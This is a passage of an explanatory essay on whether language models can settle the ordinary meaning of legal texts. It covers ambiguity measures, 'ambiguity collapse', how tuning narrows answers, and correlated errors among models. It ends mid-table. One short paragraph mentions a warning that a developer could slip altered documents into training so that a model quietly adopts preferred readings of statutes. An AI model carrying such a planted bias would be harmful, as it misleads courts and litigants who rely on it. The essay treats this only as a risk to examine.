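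The researchers also reduced disagreement by rewriting rules. They measured this using only Qwen2.5, which simulated twelve interpreters by applying a different strategy for each. When they changed one rule from requiring responses to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty to requiring them not to "promote or condone" these things, average entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who checked the revision saw no substantial change in meaning. Yet the reply about rice clearly obeys the revised rule and arguably breaks the original, which supports the suspicion that much of the disagreement was about whether silence breaks the rule. Courts can't revise a rule this way, as a legislature can, because they have to interpret the existing wording.

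Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, deal with silence by asking two questions. Each rater says whether a policy permits a case and whether it prohibits it. With q and q′ standing for the two answers (1 for yes, 0 for no), the rater's judgment is

x = (q + 1 − q′) / 2

A rater who answers "permits" and "doesn't prohibit" scores 1, one who answers the reverse scores 0, and one who thinks the policy does neither scores 0.5. If x̄ is the average over all raters, the disagreement on that case is

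d = 4x̄(1 − x̄)

The policy's overall score, DELTA, is the average of d over all cases. If four raters think the park sign prohibits bicycles and one thinks it permits them, x̄ is 0.2 and d is 0.64, a little below the entropy for the same split. d also has two parts, one for disagreement between raters and one for individual raters' uncertainty about how to classify the case.

The second part can give odd results. For example, all five raters might say that a sign about vehicles neither permits nor prohibits smoking in the park. Each would score 0.5, so d would be 1, the maximum, even though nobody is in doubt about the sign. A lawyer using the measure would need to leave out cases that the text plainly doesn't address.

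Dong and colleagues tested whether models could stand in for human raters. They wrote 20 university policies on speech, took 20 real campus controversies as cases, and had 30 Americans, split equally among Republicans, Democrats and independents, rate each policy. In the simulation, which used two 2025 models, GPT-5 invented opposed pairs of stakeholders, such as an administrator and a student activist, and Gemini 2.5 Flash gave each stakeholder's judgments. The correlation between the human and simulated rankings of the policies was 0.48, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. With only 20 policies, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from near zero to about 0.75.

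Asking a model to rate a policy's ambiguity directly worked much less well, even when the prompt told it to imagine cases and consider how far people would disagree. On a set of policies written to sound clearer or vaguer than they were, direct ratings ranked them in nearly the reverse of the DELTA order. A judge who simply asks a chatbot whether a clause is ambiguous could therefore be misled. Engel and McAdams got better estimates of disagreement from GPT-3.5, but they asked about particular objects rather than a whole policy, which may explain the difference.

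Few of these measures have been tested on real disputes. Dong and colleagues describe an exception, work by Hall and Paschal (2026) on prediction markets, where people bet on future events under written contracts. Models scored the contracts for clarity. When one contract in a pair later led to a dispute and the other didn't, the disputed one could be identified from the scores about three times out of four. This test is closer to what a court needs than agreement with survey answers is, though the result depended on a scoring guide made for those contracts.

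### Ambiguity collapse

He et al. treat disagreement among models as a problem to reduce, but Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, think it can be a sign that a term has several defensible meanings. They would be more worried if all the models had agreed on what counts as humanity's benefit, because people might then believe there was only one correct reading. They object to ambiguity collapse because a model that settles on one meaning for such a term bypasses the ways people normally argue over and justify a meaning. They don't apply the term to cases where the context makes one sense plainly right, such as a river "bank".

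"Ambiguity" can refer to two problems. A word can have distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical or emotional injury, or it can have one meaning with unclear boundaries, as "tall" does. A definition can solve the first problem without solving the second. This explains how Judge Newsom could get similar definitions of "landscaping" from two chatbots and still not know whether installing a trampoline counted as landscaping.

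Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the example of an Iowa school district that had to remove library books depicting "sex acts" under a 2023 law. The district asked ChatGPT about its books instead of reviewing each by hand. The Bible is a borderline case because some passages allude to sex acts, but a "yes" or "no" would hide that. They argue that a user who gets such an answer doesn't see the other reasonable readings, or learn that the model chose between them on grounds the user might reject. They call the second problem "normative smuggling".

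They make the same argument about *Snell*. Asking a model whether the trampoline is landscaping assumes that there is one correct answer and that the model can supply it. Most critics dispute that the model can supply the answer, but this paper disputes that there is only one. "Landscaping" might mean improving how land looks, maintaining its plants or altering the terrain. A judge would ordinarily compare such readings and defend a choice, whereas an unqualified "yes" from a model presents that choice as a fact about English.

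The example shows that a model can do this, but it is weak evidence that models usually do. ChatGPT answered "yes" but said that the job "can be" considered part of landscaping, which is a weaker claim than saying that it is. Bard left the question open, as did most answers when Grimmelmann and colleagues reran the question on a 2023 OpenAI model. The argument is strongest when the user demands a single label, as with a yes/no question or a list of books to remove.

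Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe their contribution as conceptual, and they don't estimate how often models collapse ambiguous terms, whether newer models do it less, or how often a judge would be misled. Some of the value they see in ambiguity is also open to question. For example, they argue that loose wording can hold a coalition together because its members can support a slogan without agreeing on the details. Dong and colleagues studied four public consultations in Taiwan and Austria and found no consistent sign that more ambiguous statements won support from both opposing camps. This result is tentative because the support scores came from simulated raters whom nobody had checked against people on the same topics.

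### Courts also have to choose

It may seem unfair to criticise a model for choosing one reading of an ambiguous text, since courts have to choose too. A judge can't hold that a trampoline both is and isn't landscaping. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that Hart, who devised the park rule, thought judges facing true ambiguity must make "a fresh choice between open alternatives" in the light of social aims.

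Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that people and institutions do this all the time, but answer that models are so cheap and easy to consult that one tendency can affect very many questions, and that users are more likely to treat a polished answer as final. They add that an institution's choice normally has an identifiable author, traceable reasons and a procedure for challenging it.

Judge Rosenbaum's opinion in *Deleon* shows why that last difference matters. Readers learn from it that the meaning of "physically restrained" is disputed, which court chose which reading, and what a lawyer would have to argue to change that reading, none of which they would learn from a chatbot's definition, however sensible.

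A judge who adopts a model's reading still signs the ruling, and the losing party can still appeal, but it can be hard to know what to challenge. Newsom published his questions and the answers he received, so a critic could rerun the questions. If a judge consults a chatbot privately and the answer includes only one reading, the judge may not realise there was a choice to justify, and so won't discuss it in the opinion.

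Asking the model for reasons helps only partly. Posner pointed out in his lecture that a model can produce plausible legal arguments that aren't what led to its answer. He thinks the same is true of the reasons judges publish, so the case for courts has to rest on what others can do with those reasons afterwards, not on judges' candour. A higher court can reverse a decision whose reasons are bad, and later litigants can hold a court to the reasons it gave, whereas a model's explanation in one chat doesn't commit it to anything in the next. Posner said he wants "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it" when a case could go either way.

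A model can avoid much of the problem by setting out the competing readings and leaving the choice to the court, which is one of the remedies Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose. Bard came close to this when it gave both broad and narrow definitions in its answer about the trampoline. Its answer was less decisive than ChatGPT's but would have been more useful to a policyholder in Colorado, where two reasonable readings are enough for the policyholder to win.

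## How training produces a default reading

Bard offered two readings of "landscaping", while ChatGPT offered one. Such differences depend partly on the question and partly on how training shaped the probabilities behind the answer. Training a model to predict text leads it to give a word's common uses more weight than its rare ones. Instruction tuning and preference tuning can then widen, narrow or reverse that gap.

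### Using a word and describing its use

Suppose that "toboggan" means a sled in 90 of every 100 training passages that contain it, and a knitted cap in the other 10 (invented figures). If nothing else in the passages separates the two senses, a model that gives the sled a probability of q has an average prediction error of

L = −[0.9 log q + 0.1 log(1 − q)]

This is lowest at q = 0.9. Text prediction therefore rewards a model for keeping the rare sense at its share of the text, but a judge who asks once will still probably get the sled sense. The shares also count passages rather than speakers, so a sled shop with a thousand web pages affects them more than a thousand Tennesseans who wear the cap but never write about it.

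Judge Newsom inferred in *Snell* that the answers of a model trained on everyday text can show what a word ordinarily means. Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, accept that models absorb patterns of use but doubt that their answers describe those patterns accurately. People can also use language correctly without being able to describe how they do it. Schneider and Anastasopoulos give the example of five-year-olds, who can form regular plurals but wouldn't understand a linguist's statement that they can.

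Unlike a five-year-old, a language model has read a great deal of writing about words, including dictionary entries, textbooks and forum posts. The question "What is the ordinary meaning of 'landscaping'?" looks much more like that kind of writing than like a gardener's invoice. A likely continuation is therefore the sort of thing a dictionary or a forum would contain, and the model can produce it without summarising the many passages in which people simply used the word. Waldon and colleagues call chatbots "pseudo-linguists" for this reason. They add that what people write about words varies in quality, and quote a contributor to an English-learners' forum who thought "any" should always go with a singular noun. ("I have not eaten any blueberries" is perfectly good English.)

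Waldon and colleagues' main evidence is a 2023 study by Jennifer Hu and Roger Levy. The models in it generally gave "Every child has studied" a higher probability than "Every child have studied", but when Hu and Levy asked them whether a sentence was good English, their answers could contradict those probabilities. Waldon and colleagues imagine the same mismatch in *Snell*, where a model might assign a very low probability to the phrase "landscaping work such as installing recreational equipment" and still answer "yes" to the trampoline question. That would seriously undermine Newsom's method, but the example is hypothetical. Hu and Levy's result concerns grammar rather than the scope of a word, and the models they tested are now at least three years old.

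A model that repeats what people write about words can still provide evidence of what the words mean. Lexicographers study use, so a model that repeats what they write passes on some evidence of use at second hand. Schneider and Anastasopoulos describe a 2023 test in which GPT-3 answered many language learners' questions accurately, though sometimes less accurately than the best forum reply. Tobia's vehicle survey also asked people for a judgment about a word rather than observing how they used it. The main drawback is that the model is not independent of the dictionaries. Newsom wanted something to compare with them, and a model that has learned from them can agree with them without adding any evidence.

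### Learning to answer

For instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer, researchers write examples or generate them from templates instead of using everyday speech. Some of these examples contain judgments about language. In a public set from the AI company Hugging Face, the suggested paraphrases of "what we have expected" include "what we have waited" and "what we have accustomed". Waldon and colleagues acknowledge that they picked out only a few bad examples and did not measure their effect.

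Jonathan Choi compared base models with tuned ones on questions of ordinary meaning. In a passage that Waldon and colleagues quote, he concludes that the effect of tuning "is not uniform" and depends on the question and the model family. A court therefore can't correct for tuning by assuming it always shifts readings in one direction.

Tuning can also change how much a model's answers vary. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured this in Olmo 3, a 2025 family of open models whose developers released the version from each stage of training. They gave each model the same prompts 16 times, on 15 sets of tasks, and used embeddings to measure how much the answers differed in meaning. The "Think" and "Instruct" versions went through the same stages with different data. The last stage mainly rewarded answers that a program can check,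 such as the solution to a sum. The table shows the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version | Instruction tuning | Preference tuning | Checkable rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

The Think model lost most of its variety in instruction tuning, where it learned from about 2.3 million worked solutions written by two other models. Instruct started from the tuned Think model, regained some variety by training on a broader mixture, then lost more in preference tuning. Versions trained directly with rewards, without either kind of tuning, kept 93 per cent of their variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the training data matters at least as much as the method, though they can't fully separate the two because Instruct started from Think's weights.

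Less variety in this sense doesn't always mean fewer opinions. On PRISM, a set of prompts about contested values, Think lost 78 per cent of its variety, yet its answers contradicted one another more often than they followed from one another, unlike Instruct's. Karouzos and colleagues can't tell whether Think's contradictions reflect several viewpoints or incoherence. For a legal reading, contradiction is a more useful measure than variety, since ten differently worded answers may all give the policyholder the same result.

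They also made the Think models answer without reasoning first. Accuracy fell sharply on the harder tasks, but the answers did not regain their variety in any category of task. If the models had been narrowing their answers while they reasoned, skipping the reasoning should have restored some of the alternatives. This suggests that the narrowing was already in the weights, as one would expect of a prior fixed by training. The experiment used models with 7 billion parameters and did not include legal interpretation tasks.

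Tuning doesn't have to narrow a model's answers. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure variety by the chance that two independent answers to the same question match. If people split 60 to 40 between two answers, that chance is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52. If a model splits 90 to 10, it is 0.82, so the ratio of the model's chance to people's is about 1.6. They tested four small instruction-tuned models, released between 2024 and 2026, on questions from three large opinion surveys. Three of the four began with typical ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After enough further training on real respondents' answers, all four had typical ratios close to 1.

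Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on the mismatch. If C is the chance of a match, then

|C(people) − C(model)| ≤ √KL

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the model's prediction error beyond the unavoidable minimum. A model that predicts people's answers almost as well as possible must therefore vary its answers by nearly the right amount. But the right amount of variety doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. If people split 60 to 40 and the model splits 40 to 60, C is exactly right even though the model gives the minority answer more often.

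A developer could train a model to reproduce disagreement about ordinary meaning, given enough survey answers about words. Someone would first have to collect those answers, then check that the model also did well on phrases that no survey had covered.

### A bonus for familiar text

Preference tuning depends on raters, whose judgments about language can be poor. In HelpSteer, a set of ratings published by Nvidia, a model offered "ring, wing, king and stung" as rhymes for "flung". Only "stung" rhymes. Waldon and colleagues point out that raters still gave the response 3 out of 4 for helpfulness and 2 out of 4 for correctness.

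Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) suggest a more systematic problem in *Verbalized Sampling*, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like what is familiar and to find easily read statements more believable. If raters share these tendencies, they will favour the more conventional of two equally good responses, and tuning will teach the model to favour conventional responses too.

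Zhang and colleagues write the reward for a response y as

r(y) = u(y) + α log p(y)

Here u(y) is the response's real usefulness, p(y) is the probability the base model gives it, and α is the size of the bonus for typical text. Tuning raises the average reward but charges a penalty, with strength β, for moving away from the original probabilities. This problem has a known solution:

p*(y) ∝ p(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

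Substituting the reward into it gives a factor of exp(α log p(y)/β), which is the same as p(y) raised to the power α/β. Combining that with the p(y) already there gives

p*(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β) · exp(u(y)/β)

If two answers are equally useful, the last factor cancels, and their relative shares depend only on their original probabilities raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. This power is greater than one whenever raters favour typical text at all. If the original split is 60/40 and γ is 3, the leading answer's share rises to 0.6³ / (0.6³ + 0.4³) = 0.216 / 0.280, or about 77 per cent.

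| Original split | Power 3 | Power 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 50/50 |
| 60/40 | 77/23 | 88/12 |
| 75/25 | 96/4 | 99.6/0.4 |

Lowering the temperature to 1/γ would have the same effect on a one-word answer, but tuning changes the model's weights, so a judge who samples at temperature 1 no longer gets the original 60/40 split.

The typicality bonus can widen the more common answer's lead, but it leaves an even split even and never puts the less common answer ahead. A default that differs from the dominant reading must therefore have another cause, such as unrepresentative training text or a rater preference unrelated to familiarity. That preference needn't be large. For example, if raters found the 40 per cent answer more useful by an amount equal to β, and gave no typicality bonus, tuning would turn a 60/40 split into about 36/64.

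The formula also shows why a chatbot's answers are hard to convert back into a measure of usage. In a test that Waldon and colleagues describe, Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked an unspecified version of ChatGPT Newsom's trampoline question 100 times and got a plain "yes" 68 times and a qualified answer 32 times. A judge who sees only that result can't tell whether the original split was also 68/32, as it would have been with no sharpening, or about 56/44, as it would have been with a power of 3.

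### How good the evidence for the bonus is

To test for the bonus, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of HelpSteer responses, matched by prompt and correctness rating. They measured typicality with two base models, Llama 3.1 405B (2024) and GLM 4.5 (2025), and checked whether raters found the more typical response in each pair more helpful. The estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, both clearly above zero. Going from one standard deviation below average typicality to one above raised a response's chance of being rated more helpful by 17 to 19 percentage points.

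This is good evidence that raters favour typical text, but weaker evidence that typicality is the reason. Two equally correct responses can differ in clarity or completeness, and clear writing may also be more typical. Some of the bias reported in the study could therefore be a preference for better answers.

Typicality bias isn't the only thing that narrows a model's answers. In Olmo 3's Think version, nearly all the loss of variety came before preference tuning began, so typicality bias can't explain it. It could explain more of the Instruct version's loss, 23 points of which came at the preference stage.

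Applying the formula to legal readings is an inference, because *Verbalized Sampling* tests jokes, poems, stories, simulated conversations and factual questions, but no statutes or contracts. Raters also compare whole responses rather than readings, and a response that sets out two meanings may seem as familiar as one that gives only one. The powers of 3 and 5 are illustrations. *Verbalized Sampling* estimates α from the average probability per token in long responses, while the formula uses the probability of the whole response, so inserting 0.57 into the formula would not show how far a chatbot has exaggerated the lead of one reading.

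### Asking for several answers at once

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, needs no retraining. The user asks for five jokes about coffee with their probabilities, instead of asking for one joke. They reason that a sharpened model still gives its most typical response, but the most typical response to a request for five jokes is a varied list. They prove that such a list could reproduce the base model's probabilities exactly. The proof assumes that the model can write down the right probabilities, so it shows only that the method can work.

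In creative writing, the method produced 1.6 to 2.1 times as much variety as a direct request and recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety. The larger models of 2025, such as GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, gained more than their smaller versions. But simply asking for a list, without probabilities, also helped a great deal:

| Average variety score | One at a time | A list | A list with probabilities |
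|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

The list alone accounts for roughly 60 to 90 per cent of the improvement. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found even less benefit from the probabilities. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o covered 93 per cent of them when asked for up to 100 answers, but 87 per cent when it also had to give probabilities. An 8-billion-parameter Llama covered 92 per cent without the probabilities and 94 per cent with them.

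A judge who wants to know which readings exist can therefore probably ask a model to list them all. Finding out how many people hold each reading is harder, and a longer list doesn't show that. The most relevant test in *Verbalized Sampling* had models play people who were asked to donate to charity. With the new prompt, the amounts they gave were closer to real donations, and GPT-4.1 did about as well as a smaller model trained on the real conversations. This is encouraging, but simulating a spread of donations is very different from estimating what share of speakers would call a trampoline landscaping.

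Karouzos and colleagues write that lost variety "cannot be addressed at inference time alone", that is, by changing how people use a finished model. Their experiment does not support so broad a claim, because they tested turning off the models' reasoning but not asking for several answers at once. The two papers are compatible if tuning makes alternatives less likely to appear in a single answer but does not remove them from the weights.

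### What developers decide

Developers choose the training text, write the instructions for raters and decide what counts as a good response. Waldon and colleagues note that this definition of "good" usually includes safety but rarely includes faithfulness to ordinary usage. A company that rewards caution might unintentionally teach a model to read safety rules broadly.

Developers also make choices that affect default readings more directly. In November 2024 Elon Musk announced that he was adding "all court cases" to the training text of his chatbot Grok. This may well make Grok better at law, but it could also make it a worse guide to ordinary meaning, because more of its examples of how people use words would come from judges and lawyers. Waldon and colleagues also cite a warning by Peter Henderson and others that a developer could deliberately build in preferred readings of statutes,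 since a handful of altered documents can change how a model interprets a text. They give no example of a company doing this.

Some of a chatbot's apparent default reading comes from hidden instructions rather than its weights. Companies add these instructions to each conversation and can change them without telling users. A reading could therefore change overnight without any retraining, and a judge who had recorded the question and the model's name could not find out why.

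Pruss and Allen (2025), in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, argue that consulting a model moves discretion from the judge to the developer instead of removing it. They imagine that every judge agrees to use the same model and prompt. Rulings would become more consistent and depend less on each judge's habits, but the engineers' choices in building the model would affect every case. The answers would look neutral because the judges hadn't made those choices.

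Pruss and Allen compare this with the way judges choose among dictionary definitions. In 2022 a federal judge in Florida struck down the mask mandate for public transport after finding two senses of "sanitation", active cleaning and keeping things clean. Only the second would have covered masks, and her search of a text collection suggested that the first was more common. Pruss and Allen think she picked her definitions selectively. Even if she did, she named both senses and described her search, so other researchers could redo the analysis, and they reached the opposite conclusion.

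Pruss and Allen's argument is strongest against the claim that models make interpretation objective. It doesn't show that a developer's leanings are worse than a judge's, and a company that has never heard of a case at least doesn't favour any party to it. In practice, though, the losing side can't inspect the developer's leanings, which is why Waldon and colleagues recommend fully open models. A lawyer could put the trampoline question to the version of Olmo 3 from each training stage and see where the answer changed. When Waldon and colleagues wrote in 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not release the data or weights needed for such a check on their chatbots.

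## How far copies and rival models share a default

Copies of a model have the same weights, so they give the same probabilities for the next word when they receive the same input. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 on the trampoline question, a judge who asks the question in a hundred separate chats will get about seventy yeses. The judge can then be confident that the model leans towards "yes", but has consulted only one source on whether "yes" is the right answer.

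Copies of a model all start with the same default when given the same bare question, but they can give different answers when their inputs differ. A copy given the whole policy may favor a different reading of "landscaping" from one given only the word, and two legal research services built on the same model may add different hidden instructions.

A rival company's model has different weights, so it could have a different default, and its agreement might count as a second opinion. That agreement counts for less the more often the two models are wrong about the same questions.

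### Counting independent judges

Statisticians use a formula for this that comes from survey sampling, where neighbours tend to give similar answers. Suppose that N judges answer many questions, that their errors all have the same variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. The variance of their average error is then

σ² [1 + (N − 1) r] / N

For n judges with unrelated errors, it would be σ²/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

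N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1) r)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if r is 0 and as one if r is 1. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/r, so with an r of 0.5 even a thousand judges count as fewer than two.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, applied the formula to simulated markets in which models bet on which of two answers to a question is true. They used four small open models from 2024. When copies of one model answered the questions separately, r was 0.679 on average, so ten copies count as

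10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679) ≈ 1.4

Between different models, r was 0.396, so ten agents would count as about 2.2 independent agents. The betting results fit these low counts. Markets of ten Llama 3.1 agents found the right answer 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for a single agent, and increasing the number of agents to 40 made no clear difference.

Copies draw their answers separately, but their errors are correlated because they tend to be wrong on the same questions. If p is a model's chance of a wrong answer on a particular question and p̄ is the average of p over all questions, then

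r = Var(p) / [p̄ (1 − p̄)]

If a model is wrong 90 per cent of the time on a fifth of the questions and 10 per cent of the time on the rest, the correlation r between its copies' errors is about 0.53, and ten copies count as about 1.7 independent ones. If those chances moved to 100 per cent and zero, r would be 1, and the other nine copies would add nothing.

Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.3 raised r among Llama's copies from 0.54 to 0.85. Preference tuning can also raise r. In Tulu 3, an open model family from 2024, it raised r from 0.56 to 0.80 in the version with 8 billion parameters and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the one with 70 billion. When ten Llama copies were each given a different role, such as sceptic or subject expert, r fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without any loss of accuracy.

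Begin and colleagues took their questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. Models trained on the same web pages are especially likely to get the same questions wrong on such a test, so r may well be lower on other material.

### Rival models

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared different models on a much larger scale. They used the published answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on the Helm leaderboard, and of 349 models to 12,032 questions on Hugging Face's. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong option on questions both got wrong. The average was 60 per cent on Helm, where random choice among the wrong options would give 33 per cent, and 42 per cent on Hugging Face, where it would give 13 per cent.

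Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies. A judge who consults the best model from each of two companies is therefore likely to pick a pair whose errors overlap more than usual. Kim and colleagues also had some models grade the others' answers. The graders gave weaker models too much credit because they accepted mistakes they would have made themselves. The same could happen when a lawyer asks one chatbot to check another's reading of a contract.

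In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for the probability of "yes" on each of 568 already resolved yes/no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. A model's error was its probability minus the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The correlations between the three models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and hardly changed when Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training. Under the formula, the three models would count as 1.2 forecasters.

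In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) measured how similar models' answers are when a question has no right answer. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and compared the answers using embeddings. The average similarity among one model's answers to a request was above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Between different models, it averaged 0.71 to 0.82. When they asked for a metaphor about time, most answers said that time is a river.

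### How much agreement to expect

Whether these figures are high depends on the baseline. Suppose two models each get 70 per cent of questions right. If their results were unrelated, they would both be right or both be wrong on 58 per cent of questions (0.7² + 0.3²). But if each model gets 95 per cent right on the same easy half of the questions and 45 per cent right on the hard half, they will match about 70 per cent of the time, even if their results are unrelated within each half.

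Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, made this objection to earlier work, including Kim and colleagues' paper, which Garg co-wrote. They re-analysed both leaderboards with a baseline that accounts for each question's difficulty. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

That doesn't prove the models are independent, because Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects will look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models on Helm, they found almost no excess agreement, but it reappeared among the same models as they added other companies' models. They also prove that a flexible enough baseline can account for any amount of agreement. They leave the matter open for Helm, but conclude that some shared structure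 is real on Hugging Face, where the models are more varied, because the models there clustered by developer.

The choice of baseline matters just as much for the other results. Kim and colleagues' baseline of 33 per cent depends on all wrong options being equally tempting. If one of three wrong options attracts 70 per cent of mistakes and the others 15 per cent each, two unrelated test-takers would choose the same wrong option 53.5 per cent of the time, not far below the 60 per cent on Helm.

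Spiro's correlations are even harder to interpret, because the calculation subtracts the same outcome from every forecast. Suppose that half the questions end in "yes" and that two forecasters pick unrelated numbers around 50 per cent, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.04), or 0.86. The models' average of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence of a common bias. Spiro compares this average with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research on different questions.

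Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) tested the similarity scores in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. Jiang and colleagues had used the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, 0.1 to 0.2, as a reference point, but two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20 to 32 per cent of such pairs with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The original study's pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often, though, so part of the effect remains.

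The river metaphor for time was also common in new answers, appearing in 80.5 per cent of 750 responses from 15 models. The rest were spread over many less common comparisons, so the river metaphor looks much like a default reading. However, time was one of the least varied of the twelve topics tested, so models from different companies probably agree less on most subjects.

When two models give the same wrong answer, their agreement misleads a judge just as much if the question was hard as if the models share a bias. The cause matters more for deciding whether training gave them the same bias. Comparing the models with people on the same questions is more useful for that, because people find some questions hard too.

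In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families, released in 2024 and 2025, on a task fairly close to ordinary meaning. The models judged how pairs of sentences relate, such as whether the first implies or contradicts the second. Each pair had been labelled by 100 people, and the majority label counted as correct. Together, the nine models were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent judges. On the main set of 1,000 pairs, their majority vote was right 72.0 per cent of the time, barely more than the best single model's 71.8 per cent. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same error rates would have reached about 94 per cent. Differences in difficulty between pairs, measured by how divided people were, explained at most 14 per cent of the gap between that estimate and the actual result.

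Rewording the prompt hardly changed the effective number. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered it to 1.9, so reasoning can make each model steadier without making a panel more independent.

### The newest models

Newer models also make correlated errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two chatbot responses in 400 pairs. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so together they count as only 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues also tested a wider group of six leading models and used weaker models' errors to adjust for difficulty. The average correlation was still about 0.47 after the adjustment, though this method would miss questions that are hard only for strong models.

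Using models from different companies doesn't reliably lower the correlation between them. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among three versions of Gemini. But *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of shop product labelling, reported a lower correlation between model families (0.34) than within them (0.53).

The source of the overlap is still uncertain. In Begin and colleagues' experiments, preference tuning made copies of the same model more alike. Hossain and colleagues tested whether a related kind of training makes different models more alike, and found that the average correlation among three small models under two prompts fell slightly, from 0.174 to 0.153. They trained for only 100 steps, so this result is far from conclusive. Both results could be right if tuning strengthens each model's own default without moving different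 models towards a common one. Shared training text is another plausible source. Spiro found that the models' pattern of bias across five subject areas resembled that of human forecasters before ChatGPT existed, though this comparison has only five data points.

### Legal questions

Most of these correlations come from forecasting, general knowledge and the rating of chatbot answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement on legal material. It tested 15 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 305 multiple-choice questions. On questions that models got wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, compared with 90.5 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro alone. If the models had been equally accurate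 but made independent errors, the vote would have been right on about 98 per cent.

Flaws in the test caused some of those shared errors. Several of the hardest questions depended on documents the models didn't have, and one answer option read "thirty percent (10%)". The 87 per cent would also be too high if it included questions that only one model missed, where agreement is automatic. Knowing which article of a code applies is also different from knowing what a phrase ordinarily means.

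A second estimate comes from the 500 split appeals that Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave to three models from 2024. Each model matched the courts about half the time. At that rate, the correlation between two models' errors is roughly 2A − 1, where A is how often they agree with each other. They agreed 70 to 79 per cent of the time, so the correlation was about 0.4 to 0.6, similar to the figures from outside law. An "error" here means only that the model disagreed with a divided court, and the shared summaries may account for some of the overlap.

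Models disagreed in other legal studies. On Purushothama and colleagues' plain yes/no question, the two models that tracked human opinion best were GPT-4, which answered "covered" in 77 of the insurance disputes, and the large instruction-tuned Llama, which did so in 59, so they differed on at least 18. The five models that applied Claude's rules to real chats also disagreed often.

Models can disagree often and still share errors. In the Colombian test, the models disagreed on 67 per cent of the questions, but those that answered incorrectly usually gave the same wrong answer. Copies of a model share its default on every question, while different models may share a default on only some questions. When different models agree, the reason may also be unrelated to meaning, as when two companies' models both chose option A regardless of its content.

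None of these studies measured r on disputed phrases such as "physically restrained". Measuring it would first require a standard for what counts as an error. For ordinary meaning, the natural standard is the dominant reading, which a researcher would have to find by survey.

### A bench of judges and a panel of models

Human judges aren't fully independent either. They go to similar law schools, and judges on the same bench hear the same arguments and discuss the case before they vote. The Washington Post's *Supreme Court Independence, by the Numbers* reports that the mathematician Lawrence Sirovich analysed 468 US Supreme Court decisions from 1994 to 2002 and scored the nine justices' independence at 4.68 on a scale from 1 to 9. Without the unanimous cases, the score was 6.2.

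Sirovich's 4.68 for the nine justices and Kohli's 2.2 for nine models measure different things, so they shouldn't be compared directly. As Edelman explains in *The Dimension of the Supreme Court*, Sirovich's figure is based on entropy. It describes how varied the votes were, not whether they were right. *The Secret Life of Numbers* (2006) objects that a score of 9 wouldn't be desirable, because justices could reach it only by ignoring the facts and arguments they have in common. This is the baseline problem again, since some agreement among judges comes from responding to the same case.

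Kohli's human panels are a better comparison because they did the same task as the models and Kohli scored them with the same formula:

| Panel | Task | r | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 copies of one small model (2024) | Popular misconceptions | 0.68 | 1.4 |
| 3 leading models (2026) | Better of two responses | 0.56 | 1.4 |
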